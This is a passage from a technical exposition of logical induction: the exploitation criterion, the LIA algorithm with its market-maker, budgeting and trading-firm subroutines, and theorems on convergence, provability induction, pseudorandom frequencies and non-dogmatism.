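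Whether this trader exploits the market depends on how fast the gap closes. If the gap stays at 20 cents, the trader earns 4 cents a day forever. If the gap is 1/n dollars on day n, it earns 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … dollars, which never reaches $1.65. But another trader can multiply the same orders by n. It still takes no risk, and it earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … dollars, which grows without limit, so a logical inductor must close the gap faster than 1/n.

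A trader may exploit a single kind of inconsistency and place no other bets, unlike the forecasters that EvOp compared. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as one of the main differences between their framework and the usual ways of pooling expert advice.

### Why the trader's losses must be limited

Without the lower bound, no market could satisfy the criterion. If a sentence that the axioms leave undecided costs 50 cents every day, someone who buys a share a day is n/2 dollars ahead on day n in the worlds where the sentence is true, and n/2 dollars behind in the worlds where it is false. If only the gains counted, this buyer would exploit the market, and so would someone who sold a share a day. Changing the price would not help, because the buyer's gains are unlimited at any fixed price below a dollar and the seller's at any fixed price above zero.

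Counting only real winnings would not be enough, because a gambler could then make unlimited profits against a market that has made no mistake. Suppose the market charges 50 cents for each of a series of claims that some distant digit of π is even, which is a sensible price. A gambler stakes $1 on the first claim and doubles the stake after every loss. The first win recovers all the losses and leaves a profit of $1, and the gambler then starts again from $1. If the digits behave like coin tosses, there will always be another win, so the profits grow for ever.

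But the runs of losses also get longer. Ten losses in a row leave the gambler $1,023 down, less any earlier profit, and twenty leave the gambler more than a million dollars down. The gambler's net worth is not bounded below, so this isn't exploitation. If there were a longest possible run of odd digits, the losses would be limited. The gambler would then have found a real pattern in π, and the criterion would be right to count it against the market. *The martingale index*, a paper on self-deception in betting and finance, makes the related point that people usually think of the amount invested as fixed, when in practice it may depend on how the investment performs.

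Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that profits on every round but still doesn't exploit the market. Suppose the price of a sentence swings between 40 and 60 cents for ever. The trader buys 10 shares at the low price and sells them at the high one, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. The first two rounds earn $22. The trader then pays $400 for the 1,000 shares, and while it holds them, it is $378 down in a plausible world where the sentence is false. This possible loss grows without limit in later rounds. A trader that never holds more than one share earns only 20 cents a swing, but it does exploit the market, because it never risks more than 40 cents. The lower bound on losses therefore excludes the reckless trader, but a market whose prices swing for ever still fails the criterion.

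### Why the proofs so far decide which worlds count

The set of plausible worlds shrinks as more statements are proved. If it did not, the market that charges 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2" would be safe from exploitation, because there would always be a plausible world in which 1 + 1 is not 2 and the trader has lost everything it paid.

At the other extreme, the criterion could count only the worlds consistent with every theorem, proved or not. Buying an unproved theorem would then carry no risk. Suppose a trader can quickly generate theorems whose proofs are very long, so that the first proof appears on day 1, the second on day 10, the third on day 100 and the fourth on day 1,000. The market charges 90 cents per share, and the trader buys one share of a new theorem every day. By day 1,000 it has spent $900. Someone who knew all the theorems would value its shares at $1,000. But only four of the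 proofs have appeared, and if nothing proved so far connects the other claims, they are all false in some plausible world, where the trader is down $896.

Under the actual definition, this trader does not exploit the market, because its possible losses grow without limit. To exploit the market, it has to buy one share and wait for the proof before it buys another. The share it buys on day 2 pays off on day 10, the one it buys on day 10 pays off on day 1,000,000,000, and the one it buys then pays off on a day whose number has a billion digits. It gains ten cents each time. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a cleverer trader could be faster, but even the slow one exploits the market, since its gains have no limit.

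The definition measures a trader's losses in the worst world that is still plausible and its gains in the best one, so a trader can exploit a market without ever making money. For example, almost all mathematicians think the sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is false, but Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic cannot refute it unless Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Suppose the market price of this sentence falls towards zero. A trader buys one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on, never spending more than a dollar in total. After ten purchases it owns ten shares. Because the deductive process never refutes the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which each share is worth a dollar, and in that world the trader is more than $9 ahead. The number of shares grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market even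 if the sentence is false and it has lost its dollar.

Counting gains this generously stops a market from treating a possibility as ruled out just because it looks unlikely. Yuan's version of the usual summary is that an efficient bookmaker cannot make arbitrarily large amounts of money without taking arbitrarily large risks. That is right about the risks, but the money may exist only in a world that nobody has ruled out yet. A high assessment stays in the set even if a later proof rules out the world it came from.

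### Why traders have limited time

If traders could compute for as long as they liked, one of them could work out on day n a digit of π that the deductive process will not reach for centuries, then buy or sell accordingly. If the market charged 50 cents for "this digit is even", the trader would gain 50 cents on every bet, and it could limit its possible losses by keeping only one bet open at a time. To avoid exploitation, the market would have to price such claims almost exactly right from some day on. The same would apply to any other series of questions that a program can list and settle. This requirement is very close to logical omniscience, and the trader is very close to the all-knowing bookmaker of the classical argument.

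No computable market could meet such a standard. A trader with unlimited time could run the market's own program to learn the day's prices in advance. It could then bet on a sentence that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents, buying if the price will be below 50 cents and selling otherwise. It would gain at least 50 cents each time. A trader with limited time can't always do this, because the market may take longer to run than the trader is allowed, and the trader has to place its orders as continuous formulas in prices it doesn't know yet.

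A programmer can build any finite number of theorems into a trader, even one with limited running time. This does little harm to the market. A trader with the 87,653rd digit of π built in will make money on it every day until the proof appears, but if the market then corrects the price, the trader's total winnings from that digit are finite. To exploit a market's ignorance, a trader needs an efficient method that keeps finding new mistakes forever.

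### How this differs from a Dutch book

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the criterion as a weaker form of the classical requirement that nobody can make a Dutch book against the reasoner. The two conditions differ in four ways.

| | Classical Dutch book | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Who bets | Any bookmaker, with any knowledge of logic | An efficiently computable trader whose orders vary continuously with the prices |
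| At which prices | The reasoner's prices at one time | The whole sequence of daily prices |
| For how much | Any sure loss to the reasoner, even one cent | Possible gains without limit, from limited possible losses |
| In which worlds | The reasoner loses in every logically possible world | The trader's losses stay limited in every plausible world, and its gains need to be large only in some |

The first three differences all make the criterion easier for a reasoner to satisfy. A logical inductor's prices may violate the laws of probability on any given day, and bookmakers may take money from it. But it can't forever leave open a Dutch book that an efficient trader can keep finding and whose profit is guaranteed by what the deductive process has already proved. The three failed markets above all left such Dutch books open.

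The criterion allows the market to make very large finite losses. If the market charged 50 cents for a share of "1 + 1 = 2" for the first million days and a dollar from then on, a trader who bought one share a day would make half a million dollars without exploiting the market in the criterion's sense. In the online discussion *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, someone who goes by Rob objects that the definition only covers whether a trader can make an infinite profit, not how soon the market corrects its prices. He compares two ways of finding where a curve crosses zero. Newton's method homes in on the answer, while the other method goes through all the fractions in an arbitrary order, testing one per day. Both eventually get as close as one likes, but only Newton's method is useful.

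A defender of the paper replied that half of theoretical computer science consists of results about what happens eventually, and that logical induction was meant to prove that certain properties are achievable, not to be practical. This fairly defends the research but doesn't answer the point about the definition, and the defender agreed that the property is in a sense too weak by itself. Someone who knows only that a market satisfies the criterion can conclude nothing about the price of an unproved sentence tomorrow.

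The fourth difference makes the criterion stricter than the classical condition in one respect. De Finetti's bookmaker must win in every possible world, whereas a trader needs large gains only in some plausible ones. A trader can therefore exploit some prices that are coherent, and so safe from any Dutch book.

Suppose a reasoner had coherent probabilities from the first day and never changed them, and that its language contains an endless list of yes-or-no statements whose truth the axioms do not constrain. There are 2ᵐ ways for the first m statements to turn out, and their prices add up to a dollar, so at least one of them costs no more than 1/2ᵐ dollars. A trader goes through all the combinations for every m, each day selling what it holds and putting a dollar into the next combination. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and never risks more than that. When it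 reaches the cheap combination for m = 20, a dollar buys at least a million shares, each worth a dollar in some plausible world. The possible gain grows without limit as m increases.

This trader would exploit even a reasoner who started with the probabilities that a logical inductor approaches in the limit. The criterion therefore depends on how prices move from day to day as well as on where they end up. Because it rules out even some ideal beliefs if they never change, it was far from obvious that a program could satisfy it.

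## How to compute prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm, LIA, and proved that it satisfies the logical induction criterion. Each day, a trader has to submit its order as a formula in which that day's prices are unknowns, and LIA gets the formula before it sets the prices. It can therefore calculate what the trader would do at any prices, and search for prices at which the trader has almost nothing to gain.

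### One trader and one sentence

Suppose there is only one trader, and it deals in only one sentence. At price p it buys S(p) shares, where S is a continuous function and a negative value means selling. The market can always choose a price at which the trader cannot profit:

- If S(p) is zero at some price, the market chooses that price, and the trader does nothing.
- If S(p) is positive at every price, the market charges $1. The trader buys, but a share is never worth more than a dollar.
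- If S(p) is negative at every price, the market sets the price at zero. The trader then gives shares away, which can't make it any money.

These three cases cover every possibility, because a continuous function that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero somewhere in between.

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer gave this argument in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), long before anyone had defined a logical inductor. In their game, a forecaster announces the probability of an event, a sceptic bets at those odds, and both then learn whether the event happened. They used the argument to turn laws of probability into forecasting methods. One such law is that a good forecaster's average error tends to zero. There is a continuous betting strategy that gets rich whenever this law fails, so a forecaster who always picks probabilities at which that strategy gains nothing will obey the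 law, whatever happens. But in logical induction, the truth about a sentence may arrive very late or never, so the prices must limit the trader's gains in every world that might turn out to be the real one.

### Several sentences at once

The market can't price several sentences one at a time, because a trader's order for one may depend on the price of another. Suppose φ costs p and ψ costs q, and a trader buys 1 − p − q shares of φ and 0.2 + p − q shares of ψ. The natural approach is to raise the price of whatever the trader buys and lower the price of whatever it sells. Garrabrant and colleagues define a map that does this:

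new price of φ = max(0, min(1, old price of φ + shares of φ ordered at the old prices)).

The maximum and minimum keep the result between 0 and 1. *Logical Induction* acknowledges that adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but doing so works.

Repeating the adjustment may not work. If both sentences start at 50 cents, the trader orders no φ and 0.2 shares of ψ, so the prices move to 50 and 70. It then sells 0.2 shares of φ, and the prices move to 30 and 70. The next two adjustments move them to 30 and 50, then back to 50 and 50, and the cycle repeats. At 40 cents for φ and 60 for ψ, however, the trader orders nothing, so the map leaves both prices unchanged.

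Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a point exists. By the theorem, any continuous map from a solid cube into itself, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it was. A list of prices for k sentences is a point in a k-dimensional cube, and the map is continuous because the trader's formulas are. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the one-price argument to many dimensions in a similar way.

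At a fixed point, the trader can buy only at $1 and sell only at zero. If it buys some φ, the map adds a positive number to the price of φ, and the result can equal the old price only if the price was already at its maximum. The same reasoning applies to selling and the minimum. The trader's gain on φ in a world W is

(W(φ) − price of φ) × (number of shares bought),

where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false. If the trader buys, the first factor is zero or negative. If it sells, the first factor is zero or positive and the second is negative. The gain is therefore never positive, and neither is the sum of the gains over all sentences. This holds for every assignment of true and false, including absurd ones that make both φ and "not φ" true, so this step doesn't use the deductive process at all.

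Brouwer's theorem does not show how to find the fixed point, and the prices there may not be fractions. For example, a trader that buys ½ − p² shares of a sentence at price p makes no trade only when p is √½, or about 0.7071, which cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers. So the paper's first subroutine, *MarketMaker*, accepts prices that are close enough. On day n it goes through the finite lists of fractional prices for the sentences the trader deals in. For each list, it calculates the trader's gain under every combination of true and false for those sentences, and it stops at the first list for which the largest gain is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. At 70 cents, the trader in the example buys 0.01 shares and gains 0.3 cents if the sentence is true. That is within the limit through day 8. On day 9 the limit is just under 0.2 cents, so MarketMaker has to find a closer fraction, such as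 0.707.

The search always ends because the trader's largest possible gain varies continuously with the prices and is at most zero at the fixed point. The gain is therefore below the limit at all prices close enough to that point, and some of those prices are fractions. Over all days, the trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar in any world, so it can't exploit the market, though it may lose any amount.

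### A sentence about its own price

The proof would fail if traders could react abruptly to prices. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with a sentence χ that amounts to "my price in this market today is below 50 cents". Formal arithmetic can express such a sentence with the technique Gödel used to construct a sentence about its own unprovability.

A trader that buys one share of χ when the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise gains at least 50 cents at any price, like the unlimited trader that could run the market's own program. MarketMaker would therefore search forever from day 2 onwards. The adjustment map has no fixed point for this trader, because it sends every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to zero.

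Now suppose the trader buys 0.5 − p shares instead. It buys a tenth of a share at 40 cents and sells a tenth at 60. The map sends every price p to p + (0.5 − p), which is 0.5, so the price settles at 50 cents. At that price χ is false, and anyone who sold a share would make 50 cents, but this trader neither buys nor sells. Making the trader more sensitive doesn't help it. Even if it buys a whole share at 49.9 cents and sells a whole share at 50.1, its order has to change continuously with the price, so there is still a price in between at which it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity rule as giving traders only finite-precision access to the prices.

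"Logical Induction" also proves a general result about a series of such sentences, one for each day. The nth sentence says that its own price on day n is below 50 cents. In any logical inductor, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 50 cents as n grows. If the sentences mention 80 cents instead, the prices converge to 80 cents. The paper compares this to a brain scanner that will measure, at 10 am tomorrow, how sure you are of the claim "the scanner will find me less than 80% sure of this claim." Being more than 80% sure of the claim makes it false, and being less than 80% sure makes it true. The only stable response is to be so close to 80% sure that you cannot tell what the scanner will find.

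Philip Dawid described a statistical version of this puzzle, in which each event happens exactly when the forecaster gives it a probability below 50%. The forecaster is then badly calibrated, since everything she considers unlikely happens and nothing else does. When Vovk and colleagues apply their method to this sequence, the forecasts tend to 50%, and nobody who measures them with finite precision can detect the miscalibration. A test that separates forecasts just below 50% from those at 50% does detect it, but passing that test seems to require a forecaster who randomizes. Requiring continuity is therefore a concession, but a reasonable one, since it excludes tests that no deterministic forecaster could pass.

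### Limits on losses

A market that one trader can't exploit could still be exploited by another. Setting prices against the sum of all the traders' orders doesn't solve this if the traders can lose unlimited amounts. Suppose one trader gains a dollar a day and another loses two. Their combined account falls by a dollar a day, so MarketMaker would accept the prices even though the first trader is exploiting the market.

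The second subroutine, *Budgeter*, prevents this by giving a trader a fixed budget of b dollars. It follows two rules:

1. If the original trader's net worth has already fallen to −b or lower in some world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter orders nothing from then on.
2. Otherwise it takes the original trader's order for the day and multiplies it by a factor small enough that the trader can't lose more than it has left in any plausible world.

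In symbols, the factor for day n is the smallest value, over all plausible worlds W, of

1 / max(1, loss in W from today's order / (b + net worth in W before today)).

Suppose a trader has a budget of $5 and wants to buy 20 shares. In one plausible world it is already $3 down, so it has $2 left, and today's order would lose another $8. In a second plausible world it is $1 up, so it has $6 left, and the order would lose $9. Staying within the budget requires multiplying the order by 1/4 in the first world and 2/3 in the second. Budgeter uses the smaller factor and buys five shares. This is its last purchase, because the original trader would now be $11 down in the first world, so the first rule applies from the next day onwards.

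Only the truth values of the sentences in the trader's orders matter, so a program can check the finitely many cases against the proofs so far. The proofs affect the prices only through this check. The factor varies continuously with the day's prices, and its formula uses the maximum and the reciprocal of a quantity that is at least 1, both of which a trader's formulas may contain. A trader with a budget is therefore still a legitimate trader.

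Budgeter keeps a trader from ending any day below −b in any plausible world. Once the trader stops trading, its worst-case loss cannot grow, because new proofs remove plausible worlds and never add any. Budgeter does not change the trades of a trader whose losses always stay below b. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so a large enough whole-dollar budget leaves its trades unchanged.

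### Combining every efficient trader

No general procedure can identify which programs run in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues list efficient traders as pairs of a program and a polynomial. To get a pair's order for day n, one runs the program on input n for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid trading strategy in that time, that strategy is the order; otherwise the order is empty. Every pair therefore yields an efficient trader, even if its program would run forever without the limit. Every efficient trader also appears on the list, since some pair combines its program with a sufficient time limit.

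The third subroutine, *TradingFirm*, adds these traders together. The kth trader on the list joins on day k. Nobody knows in advance how much a trader will need to risk, so the firm runs one copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b = 1, 2, 3, … and multiplies each copy's orders by 2^(−k−b).

The weights keep the firm's losses small. A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, which costs the firm at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars. The firm's losses over all k and b therefore add up to at most $2.

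The weights also leave every trader with some influence. Suppose the third trader on the list exploits the market and never loses as much as $5. The copy with a $5 budget has a weight of 2⁻⁸, or 1/256. When this copy is $2,560 ahead in some plausible world, it contributes $10 to the firm. All the other copies together can cost the firm no more than $2, so the firm is at least $8 ahead in that world. The firm's gains grow without limit as the copy's do. The late start doesn't matter, because a trader misses only finitely many days. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too.

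On any day the firm's order is a sum over infinitely many budgets, but a program can still compute it. Only the first n traders have joined by day n, and the program can calculate a limit on what each of them could have lost so far. All copies of a trader with budgets above that limit place the same order, so the program calculates this order once and multiplies it by the copies' combined weight, which is finite.

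### The algorithm

LIA combines the three subroutines. On day n it does the following:

1. It runs the deductive process to get Dₙ, the sentences proved so far.
2. It runs the first n traders on the list, each within its time limit, to get their orders as formulas.
3. TradingFirm uses Budgeter to limit these orders, then adds them up with their weights.
4. MarketMaker searches for prices at which the total order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.
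5. LIA publishes these prices and adds them to the history that it uses the next day.

LIA is a logical inductor because no efficient trader can exploit its prices. If one did, TradingFirm would exploit them too, and its possible gains would have no limit. That is impossible because MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's total gains below $1 in every world.

To see how such a market learns, suppose the firm had only two members with equal weights and $5 each, both trading shares of "1 + 1 = 2", which the deductive process has already proved. At price p, A buys 1 − p shares a day and B sells p shares. The orders cancel when p is 50 cents, so each day A buys half a share from B for 25 cents. That half-share is worth 50 cents in every plausible world, so B loses 25 cents a day. After 20 days B has run out of money and stops trading. Only A's order remains, so the price rises to $1, where that order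 is zero. In August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues presented slides that describe the general case in much the same way, with the traders mostly trading with one another and not getting much of the market's money.

Some of LIA's early prices are strange because any sentence the firm doesn't trade on a given day gets a price of zero. On the first day, that may well include "1 + 1 = 2". If a theorem stayed at zero, some trader on the list would keep buying it. Once that trader joined the firm, MarketMaker could no longer leave the price at zero.

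The proof also limits how much each trader can win, although the limit can be enormous. For the copy of the third trader with a $5 budget, the firm as a whole gains less than $1 and the other copies together lose at most $2, so 1/256 of this copy's winnings must be less than $3. The copy can therefore win less than $768 after joining. For the hundredth trader with the same budget, the limit is about 10³² dollars.

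### Every logical inductor as a market of traders

LIA is one way to meet the criterion, and there might be others that work quite differently. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that any prices that meet the criterion, however they are computed, are also the prices of some market in which every polynomial-time trader takes part.

The proof begins with any set of prices and one trader, T. It adds a second trader, M, that always places the opposite order, so that M sells whatever T buys. The two orders cancel, so the market clears at the given prices. This would work for any prices if M could lose unlimited money, but M has a finite budget. M's losses are T's gains, so if T exploits the prices, M will eventually run out of money, however large its budget, and the market will stop clearing. If T doesn't exploit them, a version of T with a budget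 can gain only a limited amount, so a large enough finite budget lets M cover its losses and keep trading forever.

The post extends this to all polynomial-time traders by adding up their orders, with M taking the other side of the total. Its justification is incomplete because it requires only that the traders' combined budget be finite. That limits their losses, but the argument needs a limit on their winnings, and the combined winnings of infinitely many traders can be infinite even if each trader's are finite. Giving each trader a small enough weight fixes this. If the most that the kth trader can win is Gₖ dollars, a weight of 2⁻ᵏ/(1 + Gₖ) keeps the combined winnings below $1. These weights may not be computable, but the claim is only that a suitable market exists.

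If M places the opposite order at every possible price, the market clears at every price, not only at the given prices. To rule out the others, M can also buy a little of any sentence priced below its given price and sell a little of any priced above it. Then the orders all cancel only at the given prices, where M makes none of these extra trades.

A comment on *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* points out that the post's market differs slightly from the one in the 2016 paper. In the paper, LIA has a single combined trader facing MarketMaker, and no trader takes the other side of its trades. It can buy at $1, for example, even if nobody is selling. The post also stresses that its result is only about prices. A program could produce a logical inductor's prices without simulating any traders, but some market of traders would still have the same prices.

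This makes the definition look less like an arbitrary test that one algorithm happens to pass. But M's orders depend on prices that somebody else has already found, so the result doesn't help us find them.

### Running time

LIA is computable but far too slow to be practical, mainly because of MarketMaker's search. Suppose the firm trades only 20 sentences and MarketMaker tries only prices in whole cents. Each sentence then has 101 possible prices, which gives about 10⁴⁰ price lists. For each list, MarketMaker has to calculate the firm's gain under about a million (2²⁰) combinations of true and false. The real search takes even longer, because the firm adds a new trader every day and the permitted gain halves every day, which may require prices much finer than a cent.

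Running the traders also takes a lot of computation. The list includes time limits of n², n¹⁰⁰ and every other polynomial, so LIA's running time eventually outgrows every polynomial. Garrabrant and colleagues note that one could define efficiency more strictly, for example by allowing only traders that run in time proportional to n². This would give a faster but "dumber" inductor, which would still have to search for prices.

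The paper gives no formula for LIA's running time, which it calls "underspecified". The construction requires a list of all pairs of programs and polynomials and a list of all possible price lists, but the paper doesn't choose an order for either, because the proof works for any order. LIA has to run a program with a time limit of n¹⁰⁰⁰ from the first day if it comes first, but not until the millionth day if it comes millionth. The order of the price lists can also change the prices themselves, because MarketMaker takes the first acceptable list it finds. Since traders respond to past prices, all later trading may then differ as well. LIA is in effect a family of algorithms that all meet the criterion but may assign different probabilities to an unproved sentence on any given day.

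## What follows from the criterion, and how it is proved

Two logical inductors can disagree about an unproved sentence on any given day, but they have a great deal in common. Garrabrant and colleagues prove about fifty theorems that hold for every market that meets the criterion, whichever algorithm sets its prices. Nearly all of them rest on the same argument:

1. Suppose that a logical inductor lacks some property. Its prices then contain an error of at least some fixed size on infinitely many days.
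2. Describe a trader that runs in polynomial time and bets against this error.
3. Show that the trader's possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit.
4. The trader then exploits the market, which contradicts the criterion.

The obvious trader for step 2 usually follows a rule such as "buy if the price is below 40 cents", which isn't allowed because the amount it buys jumps at 40 cents. The proofs replace such rules with a *continuous indicator*. Ind(x > y) is 0 when x is at most y, 1 when x exceeds y by at least a small margin δ, and rises in a straight line in between. With a margin of one cent, the trader buys nothing at 40 cents or more, half a share at 39.5 cents and a whole share at 39 cents or less.

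All the theorems below assume that the deductive process eventually proves everything that follows from some consistent set of axioms, such as those of Peano arithmetic.

### Convergence

For every sentence φ, the price Pₙ(φ) approaches a limit as n grows, which the paper writes P∞(φ).

Suppose the price of φ never settles. Then there are numbers p and ε such that the price is below p − ε on infinitely many days and above p + ε on infinitely many others. The trader that profits from this is a continuous version of the earlier one that buys low, sells high and never holds more than one share. If it owns H shares at the start of a day, its order is

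(1 − H) · Ind(price < p − ε/2) − H · Ind(price > p + ε/2),

where both indicators have a margin of ε/2. If p is 50 cents and ε is 10 cents, the trader starts buying below 45 cents and has a full share once the price reaches 40. It starts selling above 55 cents and has sold everything once the price reaches 60. It therefore gains at least 10 cents each time the price swings from one extreme to the other and back. It can never be more than 50 cents down in any world, so endless swings would let it exploit the market.

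The theorem doesn't determine the limit, and two logical inductors may approach different limits for a sentence that the axioms leave undecided. It also gives no deadline for convergence, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute one, even for theorems. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of a dollar if the sentence is a theorem. One could then test whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while also searching for a margin and a day past its deadline on which the price is outside that margin. One search must succeed, because the price of a non-theorem has a limit below a dollar (a result proved below). But no program can distinguish theorems from non-theorems in general. The same argument applies to any computable method whose probabilities go to 1 for theorems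 and to something less for everything else, so slow convergence is not just a defect of LIA.

The theorems also guarantee nothing about any particular day. If two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, a logical inductor would still meet the criterion if all its prices on day 23 were changed to zero.

### Coherence in the limit

The limiting prices P∞ obey the laws of probability. By Gaifman's work, it is enough to check three conditions:

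- If the axioms prove φ, then P∞(φ) = 1.
- If the axioms refute φ, then P∞(φ) = 0.
- If the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

If the first condition fails, a trader buys a share of φ every day, and if the second fails, it sells one every day. The third condition fails if, for example, the price of φ tends to 30 cents, that of ψ to 20, and that of "φ or ψ" to 60. A trader then waits until the deductive process has shown that φ and ψ exclude each other and the prices have nearly settled. Every day from then on, it sells one share of "φ or ψ" and buys one share each of φ and ψ. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps about 10 cents a day.

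This trader must wait until the prices have nearly settled, and there may be no way to compute when that happens. But if the condition fails, a suitable starting day exists, and some trader has that day's number built in as a constant. Nobody needs to know the right constant, because the criterion rules out exploitation by every efficient trader, including those that nobody could identify.

In the limit, therefore, Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B. This is the law that caused the trouble with the digits of π, and it can still fail on any given day. Demski's 2012 algorithm already had a coherent limit, so the theorems about what happens before the limit are more interesting.

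### Provability induction

If a polynomial-time program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1. If it instead lists sentences that the axioms refute, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 0.

By coherence in the limit, the price of each theorem eventually approaches a dollar. Provability induction adds that if the theorems in a sequence are quick to write down, the market comes to price the nth one near a dollar by day n, even if its shortest proof is astronomically long. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run as its input grows. The axioms do not prove the general claim that the output is always 0, 1 or 2, but they do prove it for each input n, since one can run the program on n and check the output. Writing down the nth instance only requires copying out the program and the number n, so provability induction applies,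 and the market comes to price that instance near a dollar by day n, even if the program would take centuries to finish.

The trader is a careful version of the one that buys an underpriced theorem, waits for the proof and then buys another. To limit its losses, it must check which of its earlier bets the deductive process has settled, but a check may take more time than it has. On day n, it therefore runs each check for at most n steps and treats the bet as open if the check doesn't finish. It may detect a win very late, but it never holds more than one unsettled share. If the price of the nth theorem on day n were 90 cents or less infinitely often, the trader would keep gaining about 10 cents a share forever.

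In their August 2016 slides, Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which prices approach the right value long before a proof could be written out. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, Gödel's technique yields a sentence G(n) that amounts to "there is no proof of G(n) with f(n) characters or fewer". If the axioms are consistent, G(n) is true, and one can prove it by checking all the short proofs, but every proof of it has more than f(n) characters. Its price on day n still tends to a dollar, because G(n) itself is quick to write down. They compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas might begin to trust new ones on sight.

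Similarly, for any computable f, the price of "no proof with f(n) symbols or fewer derives a contradiction from Peano arithmetic" tends to a dollar as n grows. The price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which covers proofs of any length, does not, because the axioms cannot prove it.

Provability induction applies to infinite lists of sentences. A mathematician can't use it to learn about a single conjecture, because any one sentence could be among the early mistakes. Every sentence on the list must also be a theorem, so provability induction doesn't apply to claims of the form "the program outputs 0 on input n" when they are true for some n and false for others.

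A related theorem applies to the three possible outputs together. If the axioms prove, for each n, that exactly one of several sentences is true, and a program can write the sentences down in polynomial time, their prices on day n come to add up to a dollar. If the total stayed at $1.10, a trader could sell one share of each and be 10 cents ahead once exactly one of them was true in every plausible world. More generally, the prices come to satisfy any linear relation between truth values that an efficient program can list. If, for every n, exactly three of seven statements are true and it is hard to tell which, the seven prices come to add up to about $3. This is stronger than inductive coherence, but it doesn't determine how the total is divided among the sentences.

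### Pseudorandom frequencies

When there is no way to tell which sentences in a list are true, the market should fall back on how often they are true. To make this precise, Garrabrant and colleagues use *weightings*. A weighting gives each sentence φᵢ a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to infinity. If all the weights are 0 or 1, the weighting simply picks out an endless subsequence. The weights must come from formulas of the kind that traders use, which an efficient program can write down and which may refer to the market's prices so far. Let tᵢ be 1 if the axioms prove φᵢ and 0 if they refute it. The list is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if, for every such weighting,

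(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

tends to p. In other words, no permitted method can pick out sentences that are true more or less often than the rest. The theorem is that if an efficient program can list the sentences, and the list is pseudorandom with frequency p, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p.

Suppose p is 10% but the price is below 8 cents on infinitely many days. A trader buys on those days, again holding at most one unsettled share in total. The amounts it buys are a permitted weighting, and the list is assumed to have no pattern that such a weighting can pick out, so a tenth of its shares pay out in the long run. It gains about two cents a share on average, and its losses stay limited because it never has much at stake. Provability induction is the special case in which p is 1, because every weighting of a list of theorems gives a frequency of 1.

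This finally gives the reasoner the one-tenth probability for a digit of π, but only for digits too far out for a trader to compute in time. The abstract of *Logical Induction* illustrates the result with the claim "the nth digit of π is a 7", which doesn't work if taken literally. A program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so a trader could bet on the correct answer, and the market has to price the claim near its true value of zero or a dollar. The body of the paper instead uses digit number A(n, n) for its nth claim, where A is Ackermann's function, which grows so fast that nobody could write out A(4, 4) in full. If those digits are pseudorandom, the market's price on day n for the nth claim, "this digit is a 7", tends to 10 cents as n grows. The price of each individual claim still eventually goes to zero or a dollar, after the deductive process reaches the digit.

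Garrabrant and colleagues assume that these digits are pseudorandom even to someone who can see the market's prices. They need this because the weightings can refer to those prices. The assumption is stronger than requiring that no polynomial-time program can predict the digits, since the prices may take far longer than polynomial time to compute.

The theorem also requires the frequency of truth to converge. In the earlier example of coins that forecasters predict more and more often, it never does, because the latest coin always dominates the average. A stronger version of the theorem covers such cases. To allow time for results to come in, it considers only weightings that put a limited total weight on the sentences between day n and some later day f(n). The market price of each prediction then approaches 50 cents.

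### Non-dogmatism

If the axioms do not refute φ, then P∞(φ) is greater than 0, and if they do not prove φ, it is less than 1.

Suppose the axioms do not refute φ but its price tends to zero. The trader that bought "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" in the earlier example then exploits the market. For each k = 1, 2, 3, …, it buys one share of φ at a price of at most 2⁻ᵏ dollars. It therefore spends at most $1, while the number of shares it owns grows without bound, each worth a dollar in some plausible world. To keep its orders continuous, it starts buying the kth share when the price falls below 2⁻ᵏ and finishes by the time the price reaches half that.

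Non-dogmatism concerns only the limit. On any given day, the market may assign probability 0 to a sentence that nobody has refuted, as LIA does for sentences that its traders ignore. The theorem also doesn't establish how far above zero the limit is. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it is at least C · 2^(−κ(φ)), where κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant that is the same for every sentence. This lower bound is higher for simpler sentences, but the result gives no value for C.

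A separate theorem covers theories with infinitely many axioms, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If a reasoner gave each axiom a probability of 50% independently of the others, the probability that the first n are all true would be 1/2ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. A logical inductor keeps this probability above some fixed positive number for every n, if a program can list the axioms and they are consistent with those already accepted.

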